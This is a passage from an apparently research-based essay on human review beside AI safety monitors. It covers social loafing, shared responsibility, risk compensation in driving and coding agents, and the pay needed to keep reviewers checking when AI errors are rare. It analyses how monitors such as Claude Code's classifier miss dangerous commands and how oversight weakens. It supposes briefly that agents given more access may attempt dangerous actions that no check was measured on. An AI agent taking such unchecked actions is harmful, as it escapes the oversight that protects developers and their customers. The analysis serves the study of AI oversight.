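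There are also reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The researchers report a p-value of 0.029, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if the robot had no effect. This appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic gives about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one about working with robots and one about visual inspection, so the groups may have differed from the start. The formal comparisons of search time and area also left out the final block, the only one in which the robot missed anything.

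In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, which Cymek and colleagues describe, participants who filled gift bags with cotton balls alongside a robot worked as fast and as accurately as they did alone, though they tended to report less effort. Together, the robot experiments make it plausible that people loaf when they work beside a machine, but do not establish it.

### What a second check adds

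Even if reviewers do slacken, two checks may still be better than one. Suppose that one checker catches a share *p* of the errors and another catches a share *q*. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so together they catch

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Two independent checkers who each catch 80% of errors together miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and catch 96%. If loafing cuts each checker's rate to 60%, they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and catch 84%, which is much worse than 96% but still slightly better than one diligent checker at 80%. The pair does worse than that one checker only if each catches less than about 55%.

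An AI monitor doesn't loaf, which limits how far the pair's combined catch rate falls. If the monitor still catches 80% and only the reviewer drops from 80% to 60%, together they catch 92%.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied the guarding of nuclear sites. If each additional person lowers individual reliability by about 15%, as Sagan assumed, crews of two or three still outperform one person, but larger crews eventually do worse than one person.

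The robot study shows how a human-robot pair can do better than a person working alone, even though the person in the pair has become worse. The table is based on the final block, which had 24 defects, and on the assumption that people left the robot's correct marks in place. The figure for a person alone, however, is the lone group's average over the whole session.

| Who checks the boards | Defects caught | Defects missed |
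|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 19.0 | 5.0 |
| Person alone | 19.3 | 4.7 |
| Robot, then a person as attentive as participants were behind the robot | 22.3 | 1.7 |
| Robot, then a person as attentive as participants were alone | 23.2 | 0.8 |

Adding the robot cut the number of missed defects from 4.7 to 1.7, so a factory manager would be right to install it. But if people had stayed as attentive as when they worked alone, only 0.8 would have been missed. Their loss of attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects, and a manager who compared only the totals before and after installation would not notice this.

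The multiplication is valid only if the reviewer is as good at catching the monitor's misses as at catching other errors, which isn't the case when they share blind spots. Suppose there are 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and two checkers each catch 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 80 in total. Multiplying their overall miss rates gives a combined catch of 96. Calculating separately for each kind of error gives only 87, because together they catch nearly all the obvious errors but only about seven of the subtle ones. If both checkers missed exactly the same 20 errors, the second check would add nothing.

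Reviewers and AI monitors may well share blind spots. When both read only the text of a command, one that looks harmless can fool both. The robot study avoided this problem because the experimenters chose which defects the robot would miss. Participants working alone found 85% of the five defects the robot missed and about 80% of all defects, so the robot's misses were no harder to find than average. A real monitor will tend to miss the harder cases, so the 66% that participants caught when working behind the robot could overstate what a reviewer would catch.

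People and machines can also have different blind spots, so each can catch some of what the other misses. According to Cymek and colleagues, robotic vision systems sometimes mistake dust or oil for a fine crack, while people can often tell the difference fairly well. A company therefore needs to know what share of the monitor's misses its reviewers catch, because reviewers could have an excellent overall catch rate and still miss nearly everything the monitor missed.

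Loafing itself makes the reviewer's misses overlap with the monitor's. A reviewer who sees the monitor's verdicts and relaxes will probably relax most on the items it passed, which include everything it missed.

### Sharing responsibility with a machine

Diffusion of responsibility seems to need somebody else to be responsible. An AI monitor can't feel guilty, lose its job or stand trial, so people might be unable to pass responsibility to it as they would to a colleague. Social loafing doesn't depend on blame, because a reviewer can think extra effort is pointless whether or not the other checker is a moral agent.

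Kirchkamp and Strobel expected this difference and tested for it with 399 people. One or two deciders chose between an equal split of money and a split that gave each decider slightly more and a third person much less. With two deciders, the unequal split took effect only if both chose it. In some groups a computer made the second decision, choosing each split as often as people had in earlier sessions.

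In Kirchkamp and Strobel's study, people who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible for the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who shared the decision with another person. Those who shared it with a computer felt about as responsible as those who shared it with a person (2 points less, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 less to 4 more). The gap between deciding alone and deciding with a computer would therefore be about 16 points, although Kirchkamp and Strobel did not test it directly. Feelings of guilt and choices did not differ significantly.

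People reported feeling less responsible when they shared a decision, and the machine's inability to take blame made little difference. But part of that drop was accurate, because no single decider could impose the unequal split. Similarly, a reviewer whose approval is one of two required checks has less influence over the outcome, so feeling less responsible is not necessarily an excuse.

Newer experiments suggest that a machine's power to act, rather than its mere presence, lowers people's sense of control. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, asked people to stop a growing circle before they lost too many points. Sometimes they worked alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a simple program with a smiling face, which could also stop the circle. People felt less in control of the result when Bobby could act. In a second experiment, where Bobby could only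 watch, people felt as much in control as those working alone, according to Dolan (2026) in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*. The two experiments had 123 and 102 participants.

Control is not the same as responsibility, and people whose partner can step in do have less control. Still, the result suggests a testable prediction. If reviewers respond as these participants did, they should feel more strongly that the outcome depends on them when a monitor only records an action than when it can block the action.

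Studies disagree on whether the type of partner matters. Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which a physical robot lowered people's sense of control but a mechanical pump did not. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis, reports similar online experiments in which people felt less control with any partner, including one described as a preprogrammed computer. An AI monitor that explains its verdicts in fluent English presumably resembles a mechanical device less than most software does.

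Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, found that people assign more responsibility to a person whose teammate is an AI than to one whose teammate is human. Across four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had processed loans badly, for example by discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. In one study, people who imagined themselves on the team gave themselves 48 out of 100 points of responsibility when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a human. The other studies found differences of 9 to 14 points, whether people were judging themselves or somebody else. The researchers attribute this to a belief that an AI has less freedom than a human to choose what it does.

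These results don't rule out diffusion, because none of the studies included a person working alone. People could take more of the blame when working with an AI than with a colleague, and still take less than they would alone. The participants were also imagining harm that had already happened, and a reviewer who would accept blame after a disaster may still read commands less carefully beforehand.

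Delegating a whole task may have a different effect from working on it jointly. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), a laboratory experiment suggested that decision-makers can shed guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a 2026 experiment, 300 adults judged legal decisions that a human made with varying amounts of help from an AI. As the AI's role grew from small to large, their rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. But the scenarios also gave the human less authority as the AI's role grew, so the lower ratings may be fair.

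How a company presents the arrangement could also matter. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), people held discussions with a generative AI agent through different interfaces. Participants with strong preferences about the outcome reported less loafing when the interface placed everyone, including the agent, at a round table, but those with more flexible preferences reported no difference.

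Liu and Wu (2026) tested this more directly in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They changed what doctors believed about their responsibility and then measured their work. They randomly assigned 96 physicians to four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis from ChatGPT and could then revise their answer.

Physicians who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 50% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 59% in a control group. The difference was suggestive but not significant (p = 0.07). Those who read that they were fully responsible scored 60%, no better than the control group. Physicians who were reminded of their responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed did best, at 72%.

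In this experiment, blame could fall on the developers, though not on the AI itself. Liu and Wu did not ask the physicians how responsible they felt, so diffusion is only a possible explanation for the lower score. The physicians' first diagnoses, made before they saw the AI's answer, were about equally accurate in all four groups. If sharing responsibility did any harm, it therefore affected how they handled the AI's advice, not how well they worked beforehand. That fits loafing on one task better than a general loss of motivation. The reminder is a limited remedy for AI review because it appears only when the person and the AI disagree, so it does nothing about errors that both have missed.

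## Risk compensation

Risk compensation means behaving more riskily because a safeguard makes an activity seem safer. People "use up" the additional safety, as James Hedlund put it in a lecture to injury-prevention researchers. For instance, a developer who trusts Claude Code's classifier could run four agents at once or give one of them the password to a live database. This differs from loafing, in which a reviewer checks the same work less well. The developer could still read every command that reaches the screen as carefully as ever, so a test that counted only the share of errors caught would not detect the added danger.

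Most of the evidence comes from driving, where researchers have argued about the size of the effect for fifty years.

### Three versions of the claim

The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drivers want to be safe, but they also want to arrive early, and a device that makes crashes less harmful makes driving fast less dangerous. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) describes how a driver might respond to a new airbag. The driver may keep all the extra safety, give all of it up to drive faster, or give up only part of it. A driver who values speed highly enough may even end up less safe than before. The theory does not predict which of these will happen.

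In *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), Peltzman reported that, according to technical studies, annual American road deaths would have been 20% higher without the safety devices that the law required. He concluded that drivers' responses and other offsets had cancelled virtually all of this benefit. The devices saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

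Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis is stricter. In the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), he argues that people have a target level of risk, much as a thermostat has a target temperature. When driving feels safer than the target, they drive less cautiously until the accident rate returns to its old level. In one of his examples, if cigarettes became half as deadly, smokers who cared about their health as much as before would smoke twice as many. On this view, only a stronger desire to be safe permanently lowers the accident rate.

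The third version says only that people give back some of the gain. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, offers a simple way to express how much:

actual safety gain = (1 + *f*) × expected safety gain

The expected gain is what engineers would predict if nobody changed their behaviour, and *f* measures how people respond to the safeguard. If *f* is 0, they do not respond. If it is −1, they cancel the whole gain, as Wilde's theory predicts, and between −1 and 0 they cancel part of it. Below −1 the safeguard does net harm, and above 0 people become more careful and add to the gain.

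In all of these versions, people can take more risks without caring less about safety. A driver who values safety as much as before may still speed up once speed is less dangerous, so greater risk-taking beside an AI monitor would not show that safety motivation had fallen. Motivation is unusually important in Wilde's version, however. If people's target levels of risk set the accident rate, a monitor would not reduce accidents in the long run unless it changed those targets, and making people care even slightly less about safety would cause a lasting increase in accidents.

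### Belts, helmets and brakes

Other economists who tried to reproduce Peltzman's near-total offset found less offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the safety devices' direct benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none.

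Seat-belt laws allow a better test because American states introduced them in different years. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) used this staggered timing to analyse road deaths from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. If belted drivers had become more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists would be expected to rise, but most models showed no such increase. But when the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of four models linked tightening an existing belt law to more deaths among people outside the car.

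Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant support for risk compensation. Belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated, but that may be because the most reckless drivers were the last to start wearing them.

Evans studied states that repealed their motorcycle helmet laws. Deaths rose by about as much as the loss of protection predicted, so riders do not seem to have compensated by riding more carefully. This rules out an *f* near −1, but not a small adjustment in riders' behavior.

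The evidence on anti-lock brakes, an early form of driver assistance, is less reassuring. These brakes stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and the car usually stops sooner. In the study with the strongest design, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. An earlier analysis of German crashes had predicted that fitting the brakes to every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. The Munich cabs with anti-lock brakes were in fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, with no overall difference.

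Wilde takes this as evidence that drivers keep to a constant target level of risk. Evans thinks they adjusted only partially, because the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented. The Munich researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Some of the lost benefit therefore came from lower vigilance rather than a decision to take more risk, and crash counts alone probably cannot separate the two.

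Two studies of whether drivers take more risks with anti-lock brakes had different results. For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), researchers filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely but were no faster, perhaps because the traffic was dense. The researchers did not assign drivers to cars, so drivers who like to follow closely may have preferred cars with anti-lock brakes. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, avoided that problem by lending people instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. It found no significant difference in speed, following distance or overtaking, but a month may not be long enough for drivers to learn what the new brakes can do.

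A later NHTSA analysis, summarised in the Federal Register's *Technical Report on the Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars* (2009), found that ABS had close to zero net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%. This could be because drivers went faster, or because ABS let them steer while braking hard and they swerved off the road. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13%, the opposite of what Peltzman reported for safety devices in general. Non-fatal crashes fell by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks, according to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009).

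Winston's team studied records of individual drivers because state totals can mislead if careful people buy the safer cars first. In a sample of 1,307 drivers in Washington State, careful people did. After allowing for this, the team found that neither airbags nor anti-lock brakes had a significant effect on the chance of an accident or on its severity. They suggest that drivers traded the extra safety for quicker trips. However, they had no data on how anyone drove, and only 32 of the 646 accidents in the original sample involved even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit from airbags.

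### Why people rarely give back the whole gain

Evans placed 24 changes to traffic systems on the scale of *f*, and they were spread across all of it. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took curves faster than drivers without them but still had a larger margin before skidding. In a test on private roads, drivers whose cars could accelerate harder pulled out into smaller gaps. The extra power would have added half a second to their safety margin, but the smaller gaps removed 0.37 seconds of that, or about three quarters. At the far end of the scale, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians, relative to the number crossing, at painted crosswalks as at unpainted ones. Evans thinks the paint gave people a false sense of security, though cities presumably don't choose at random which crossings to paint.

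That spread is hard to reconcile with a constant target level of risk. So is the long-term record, since American road deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde replies that the relevant rate is deaths per person or per hour on the road, and that accidents per person have shown no downward trend. Evans answers that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours comes close to eliminating such differences.

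Traffic, speed limits and habit also restrict how much faster people drive when driving becomes safer, and few drivers are trying to save every second. Evans points out that people leaving work will wait for a slow lift and stroll to their cars, so it is odd to suppose that they then start weighing seconds against the risk of death.

People are more likely to adjust their behaviour when they can see or feel the safeguard. According to *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence*, better brakes encourage faster driving but a shatterproof windscreen does not. Evans knew of no measurable response to a safety change that road users could not notice. People also seem to respond more to devices that prevent crashes than to devices that make them less severe. Evans's explanation is that frequent small losses influence drivers more than unlikely disasters do, so a likely $20 fine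 slows them down more than the small chance of dying. Finally, people compensate only if the riskier behaviour has some benefit and they are free to choose it.

Developers who use coding agents meet all these conditions. They can see that auto mode is on, and it prevents mishaps rather than making them less severe. Longer runs save them hours, and they decide which tasks and permissions the agent gets. Someone who reads whatever scans the hospital sends has much less room to adjust their behavior.

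### How much extra exposure cancels a safeguard

Suppose that a safeguard removes a share *e* of the harm at a given level of exposure, and that people then increase their exposure by a factor *k*. Harm changes by a factor of

(1 − *e*)*k*

The gain disappears when *k* reaches 1/(1 − *e*). On Evans's scale, *f* equals −(1 − *e*)(*k* − 1)/*e*.

| Share of harm removed (*e*) | Exposure at which the gain vanishes (*k*) |
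|---|---|
| 20%, an early official estimate for airbags and injuries | 1.25 times the old level |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 89%, the share of dangerous commands that Claude Code's classifier blocked in Anthropic's comparison | about 9 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The stronger a safeguard is, therefore, the more extra risk it takes to cancel its benefit. A driver whose airbag prevents a fifth of injuries loses the benefit by taking 25% more risk. A developer who doubles an agent's activity behind a monitor that prevents 89% of harm still has only 22% of the original harm, and has given up about an eighth of the monitor's benefit (*f* is about −0.12). Cancelling all of it would take about nine times the activity, but a developer can run agents for nine times as many hours without much trouble, while hardly anyone could drive nine times as much.

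The threshold of nine holds only if nobody was checking before. If a developer used to catch half of the dangerous commands by hand and now leaves them all to the classifier, the starting point is 50% of the harm, not 100%. The gain then disappears when exposure reaches about 4.5 times its old level (0.5/0.11).

Rare and very severe harms weaken the reassurance of a high catch rate much further. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions a year, of which 99 would cost $1,000 each and one would cost $1 million. The monitor stops 90% of the ordinary ones but always misses the severe one. It therefore reduces the expected cost from $1,099,000 to $1,009,900, a saving of only 8%. An increase in exposure of about 9% across the board would cancel that saving, even though the monitor catches 89% of all dangerous actions.

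Wider permissions have a similar effect because they change how bad a mistake can be. If an agent acts three times as often and each mistake does three times as much damage, harm without the monitor grows ninefold, which cancels nearly all the benefit of an 89% catch rate. That rate may not hold either, since Anthropic measured it on particular commands, and an agent that runs overnight with more access may attempt others.

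People might correct their overconfidence if they saw the consequences. Wilde's thermostat depends on this feedback. Drivers who overestimate a new safety device see more accidents and become cautious again. But Wilde accepts that actual risk can stay away from the target for as long as people consistently misjudge it. Someone who loses a file every month will soon learn how much protection the monitor gives, while someone whose agents could destroy a customer database once in twenty years could stay overconfident for an entire career.

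### Longer runs with fewer interruptions

Exposure to coding agents is rising. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the previous default. This number happens to match the threshold in the table, but it does not measure *k*, because the approval prompts were interruptions too. Removing them lengthens the gaps even if developers ask for the same work.

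The interviews in the same article come closer to showing a change in behaviour. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions at once. Zhou says of the company's overnight runs, "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload." Nuro had considered it too dangerous to skip permission checks altogether, so the classifier probably led the company to allow runs it would otherwise have forbidden. That is compensation in Peltzman's sense, and it may well be sensible. But the evidence is one customer's account on a vendor's website. Agents also became more capable over the same period, so developers might have given them longer tasks under any system of approval.

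Not everyone who switches to auto mode takes on more risk. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, wanted the speed of running agents without permission checks, but not the danger. For a developer who already ran agents without those checks, auto mode adds a check and need not add risk.

Some users also hold back where a mistake would be expensive. Kunsman goes back to verifying each step by hand when an agent touches production infrastructure, and says, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." In the example with the $1 million error, a developer who let ordinary exposure grow ninefold but kept severe exposure at its old level would face an expected cost of $1,089,100, still slightly less than without the monitor. This selective restraint is what one would expect from people whose safety motivation is intact, but the average length of agent runs does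 not show it.

### Outcomes in breast screening and software

The best evidence on net outcomes comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers.

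The organisers thus used part of the AI's benefit to save labour. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) recounts that an earlier analysis had found 44% less scan reading. AI-supported screening still caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group, without raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, or within two years of the last one, occurred in 1.55 women per thousand in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

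This is strong evidence that a safeguard can remain effective after a large cut in human checking. It is weaker evidence about risk compensation, because the protocol fixed how radiologists used the AI and they could not respond by taking on riskier work. Gommers and colleagues also compared whole systems and did not measure how carefully radiologists read with and without the AI. The radiologists may have become less vigilant while the AI more than made up for it, as the robot did in the circuit-board experiment.

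In software, exposure could grow freely, and management demanded that it should. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

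The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Each human reviewer had roughly twice as many pull requests to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The total number of reversals did, as the formula would suggest. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, AI increased each developer's pull requests by 80% and reversals by 40%, so each change was about a fifth less likely to be a reversal. The increase in total reversals is more relevant to a company that cares about how many failures its customers see.

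Reversals are also a crude measure of harm, because developers only reverse a change if they notice a problem, and they usually do so soon after the change. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the company was unusually favourable to it, with no limits on spending.

Reviewers started working with an AI reviewer at about the same time as their workload doubled, so the silent approvals may reflect the extra work rather than fading vigilance. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes, which would be unexpected if reviewers had stopped caring. To find out whether the AI reviewer made people less careful, the company would have had to switch it off for some of them while keeping their workload the same.

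## What it costs to keep reviewers attentive when errors are rare

A reviewer who checks less when working with an AI monitor may have noticed that checking seldom finds anything. Suppose a developer spends a minute reading each of 1,000 commands that the monitor has passed, nearly 17 hours in total, and finds one dangerous command. The developer could reasonably decide that the reading isn't worth the time, while caring about safety as much as ever. Economists have modelled this decision and calculated what it would cost an employer to change it.

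### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human–AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A company might get its best results from a very reliable AI and an attentive reviewer, but that attention is so expensive that the company may rationally delay the better AI, run it unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Athey, Bryan and Gans, similarly shows in a model that an employer who wants effort from a person is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

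*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of its own and states the assumptions. The company can't see how hard the reviewer works, so it pays according to whether the final outputs are correct. The reviewer finds effort burdensome, knows how often the AI errs, and chooses the level of effort that brings the best return. A reviewer who makes no effort submits the AI's output unchanged, which is nearly always right if the AI is good.

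In the simplest version, the reviewer either checks an item or lets it through. Checking costs *c* in time and effort. The AI errs on a share *p* of items, a reviewer who checks finds every error, and each catch earns a reward *b*. One check therefore earns *pb* on average, and checking pays only if

*pb* ≥ *c*, which means *b* ≥ *c*/*p*

If a check costs the reviewer $1, the reward for catching an error has to be $10 when the AI errs on 10% of items and $1,000 when it errs on 0.1%.

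The company's total cost depends on what it can observe. If it can verify that a reviewer caught an error, it pays a reward only when that happens. If it sees only whether the final output was correct, it has to pay the same reward for every correct item, including those the AI got right without help.

| AI error rate (*p*) | Reward needed (*c*/*p*) | Cost of 1,000 items, paying per catch | Cost of 1,000 items, paying per correct output |
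|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Paying reviewers for each error they catch keeps the bill flat, but it makes their income uncertain. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who diligently checks 1,000 items has a 37% chance of finding nothing and earning nothing, so most people would want a higher average wage to accept this. Reviewers would also have a reason to report doubtful cases as errors, so somebody would have to check their reports.

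Yin and colleagues prove that when pay depends only on whether outputs are correct, the minimum payment grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even under more elaborate rules such as a bonus for reaching an accuracy target. It may grow much more slowly under these rules, however, because the minimum they derive for them depends on the logarithm of 1/*p*. For a reviewer who doesn't mind financial risk, that minimum triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the minimum for simple payments rises a hundredfold. The proof doesn't cover payment for verified catches, because that requires a record of what the AI proposed.

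### What a reviewer's own concern is worth

Reviewers don't work only for bonuses. Let *m* stand for how much a reviewer cares about catching an error, in the same units as the reward. Checking is then worthwhile if

*p*(*b* + *m*) ≥ *c*

With this term, a reviewer can stop checking even though their motivation hasn't changed. Suppose a reviewer gets no bonus, values each catch at $100 (*m*) and reviews commands of which 2% are dangerous. A check costs $1 and is worth $2 on average, so the reviewer checks. The company then installs a monitor that removes nine out of ten dangerous commands before the reviewer sees them. About 0.2% of the remaining commands are dangerous, so a check is worth 20 cents and the reviewer stops, although *m* is still $100. If the company switched the monitor off, this reviewer should start checking again, but one who had also come to care less might not.

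The formula also gives a price for lost motivation. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who values a catch at $80 needs a bonus of $20. If that value, *m*, falls to $50, the bonus must rise to $50. For every 1,000 items, the increase costs a company $300 if it pays per catch and $30,000 if it pays per correct output. Lost motivation matters most when reviewers are only just willing to check. At very low error rates it may change nothing, because even a reviewer with an *m* of $100 would already have stopped checking.

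Whether a reviewer should keep checking depends on how much harm a missed error does. With an error rate of 0.1% and harm of $500 per error, a $1 check prevents 50 cents of harm on average, so the reviewer should stop. If each error does $1 million of harm, the same check prevents $1,000 of harm on average, but a reviewer who values catching an error at $100 expects a benefit of only 10 cents. This gap is smaller for developers who run agents on their own files, because they bear some of the harm themselves, than for paid raters, who bear almost none.

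Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion about output in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a worker with limited time can put more effort into each project or complete more projects. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it accurately spends less effort on each project, and total performance rises. A worker who overrates the AI reduces effort too much, and over some range a better AI can then make the joint result worse. If the worker underrates the AI, performance still improves, but more slowly.

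Reviewers likewise act on the error rate they believe, not the true one. Suppose a check costs $1 and catching a dangerous command is worth $100. If 2% of commands are dangerous, each check is worth $2, but a reviewer who believes the rate is 0.5% will value it at 50 cents. Such a mistake can last. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough. A reviewer who has stopped checking has few chances to learn that errors have become more common.

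### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, described in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), offered early evidence that people make less effort when they work with a better AI. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, which their résumés did not show directly. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had help from an AI and were told whether it was right about 75% or about 85% of the time. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé.

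The change is in the direction the formula predicts, but the formula doesn't easily explain its size. When the error rate falls from 25% to 15%, the reward needed for a $1 check rises only from $4 to about $6.70. Accuracy also changed less than popular accounts suggest. As Collins reads the paper's figures, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, by contrast, describes the recruiters with the better AI as making worse decisions than those with no AI.

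The better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had accepted all its recommendations. Their interventions lowered the score by about ten percentage points, so Collins argues that people should be removed from simple prediction tasks like this one rather than urged to pay attention. Collins also doubts that the difference in decision quality would replicate. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in several phrases as well as in the percentages (one had been performing "very well", the other "well"), and the main result only just reached statistical significance. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

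Later work also supports the finding that people make less effort, but not the idea that they simply obey the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident but still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a similar result among hundreds of radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them, but those with access to it did no better on average than those without. They gave too little weight to the AI's view and overlooked that it was often based on the same information as their own.

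A company that pays reviewers for effort may therefore get more mistaken corrections as well as more caught errors. It can at least avoid rewarding the mistaken corrections by rewarding verified catches rather than disagreement with the AI.

### Cheaper ways to buy attention

A company can also make checking worthwhile without raising the reward, for example by sending reviewers only the items on which the AI is likely to be wrong. If 1% of items contain errors, but all the errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the items, the error rate in that tenth is 10% and the reward needed drops from $100 to $10. For this reason, Bastani and Cachon favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was likewise to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the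 AI's prediction added almost nothing. But with this approach, as in Claude Code's auto mode, nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

Making each check easier helps as well. Cachon recommends anything that speeds up inspection, and halving *c* halves the reward needed.

A company can also add planted errors, which are known faults put into the work on purpose. If they make up a share *s* of the items, and reviewers value catching them as much as catching real ones, the condition becomes

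(*p* + *s*)(*b* + *m*) ≥ *c*

At a real error rate of 0.1%, planting errors in another 2% of items lowers the value a reviewer must place on each catch for checking to be worthwhile from $1,000 to about $48. A reviewer who values every catch at $100 would then check without a bonus. But a reviewer who checks in order to protect customers may place no value on finding a planted error. Planted errors then add only *sb* (the planting rate times the bonus per catch) to the value of a check, so a reviewer who values only real catches at $100 needs a bonus of about $43 per catch.

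In Yin and colleagues' model, the company pays reviewers a bonus only for catching planted errors, called sentinel tasks, so it doesn't have to rely on their goodwill. It can make these tasks by altering the AI's answers or reusing its past mistakes, and it knows the right answers in advance. Reviewers can't tell which items carry the bonus without checking, so they have a reason to check them all. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of catching an error equals the reviewer's effort, from 0 to 1, and the cost to the reviewer is half the square of that effort. The reviewer does best by choosing an effort equal to the share of planted items multiplied by the bonus. If the company plants errors in 5% of items and pays a bonus of 16, the reviewer chooses an effort of 0.8, no matter how rarely the AI itself makes mistakes.

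They tested the scheme as a way to buy labels for statistical estimates, using an opinion survey and a protein dataset. It reached the same precision for about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the proteins. The workers were simulated and responded to bonuses exactly as the model predicts, so the savings may not carry over to real reviewers, who might learn to recognise the planted errors or resent them.

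Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested incentives on people. They note that accepting an AI's answer takes no effort, while solving a problem does. If a right answer earns $1, a wrong one loses $1, and the effort of solving the problem is as bad as losing 20 cents, a rational person will accept the AI's answer even when the AI is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. People who know exactly how good the AI is can therefore still over-rely on it, meaning that they accept its judgment when it is wrong.

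The 180 participants classified up to 30 distorted images and could either accept the AI's answer or solve each image themselves. Holstein and colleagues compared three ways of paying them:

- The first group earned a fixed reward for every correct answer.
- The second group earned half that reward for a correct answer and the other half only if they had solved the image themselves.
- The third group also earned half the reward for a correct answer. Their bonus for solving an image themselves was twice as large as the second group's, but it applied only where the AI's confidence was low.

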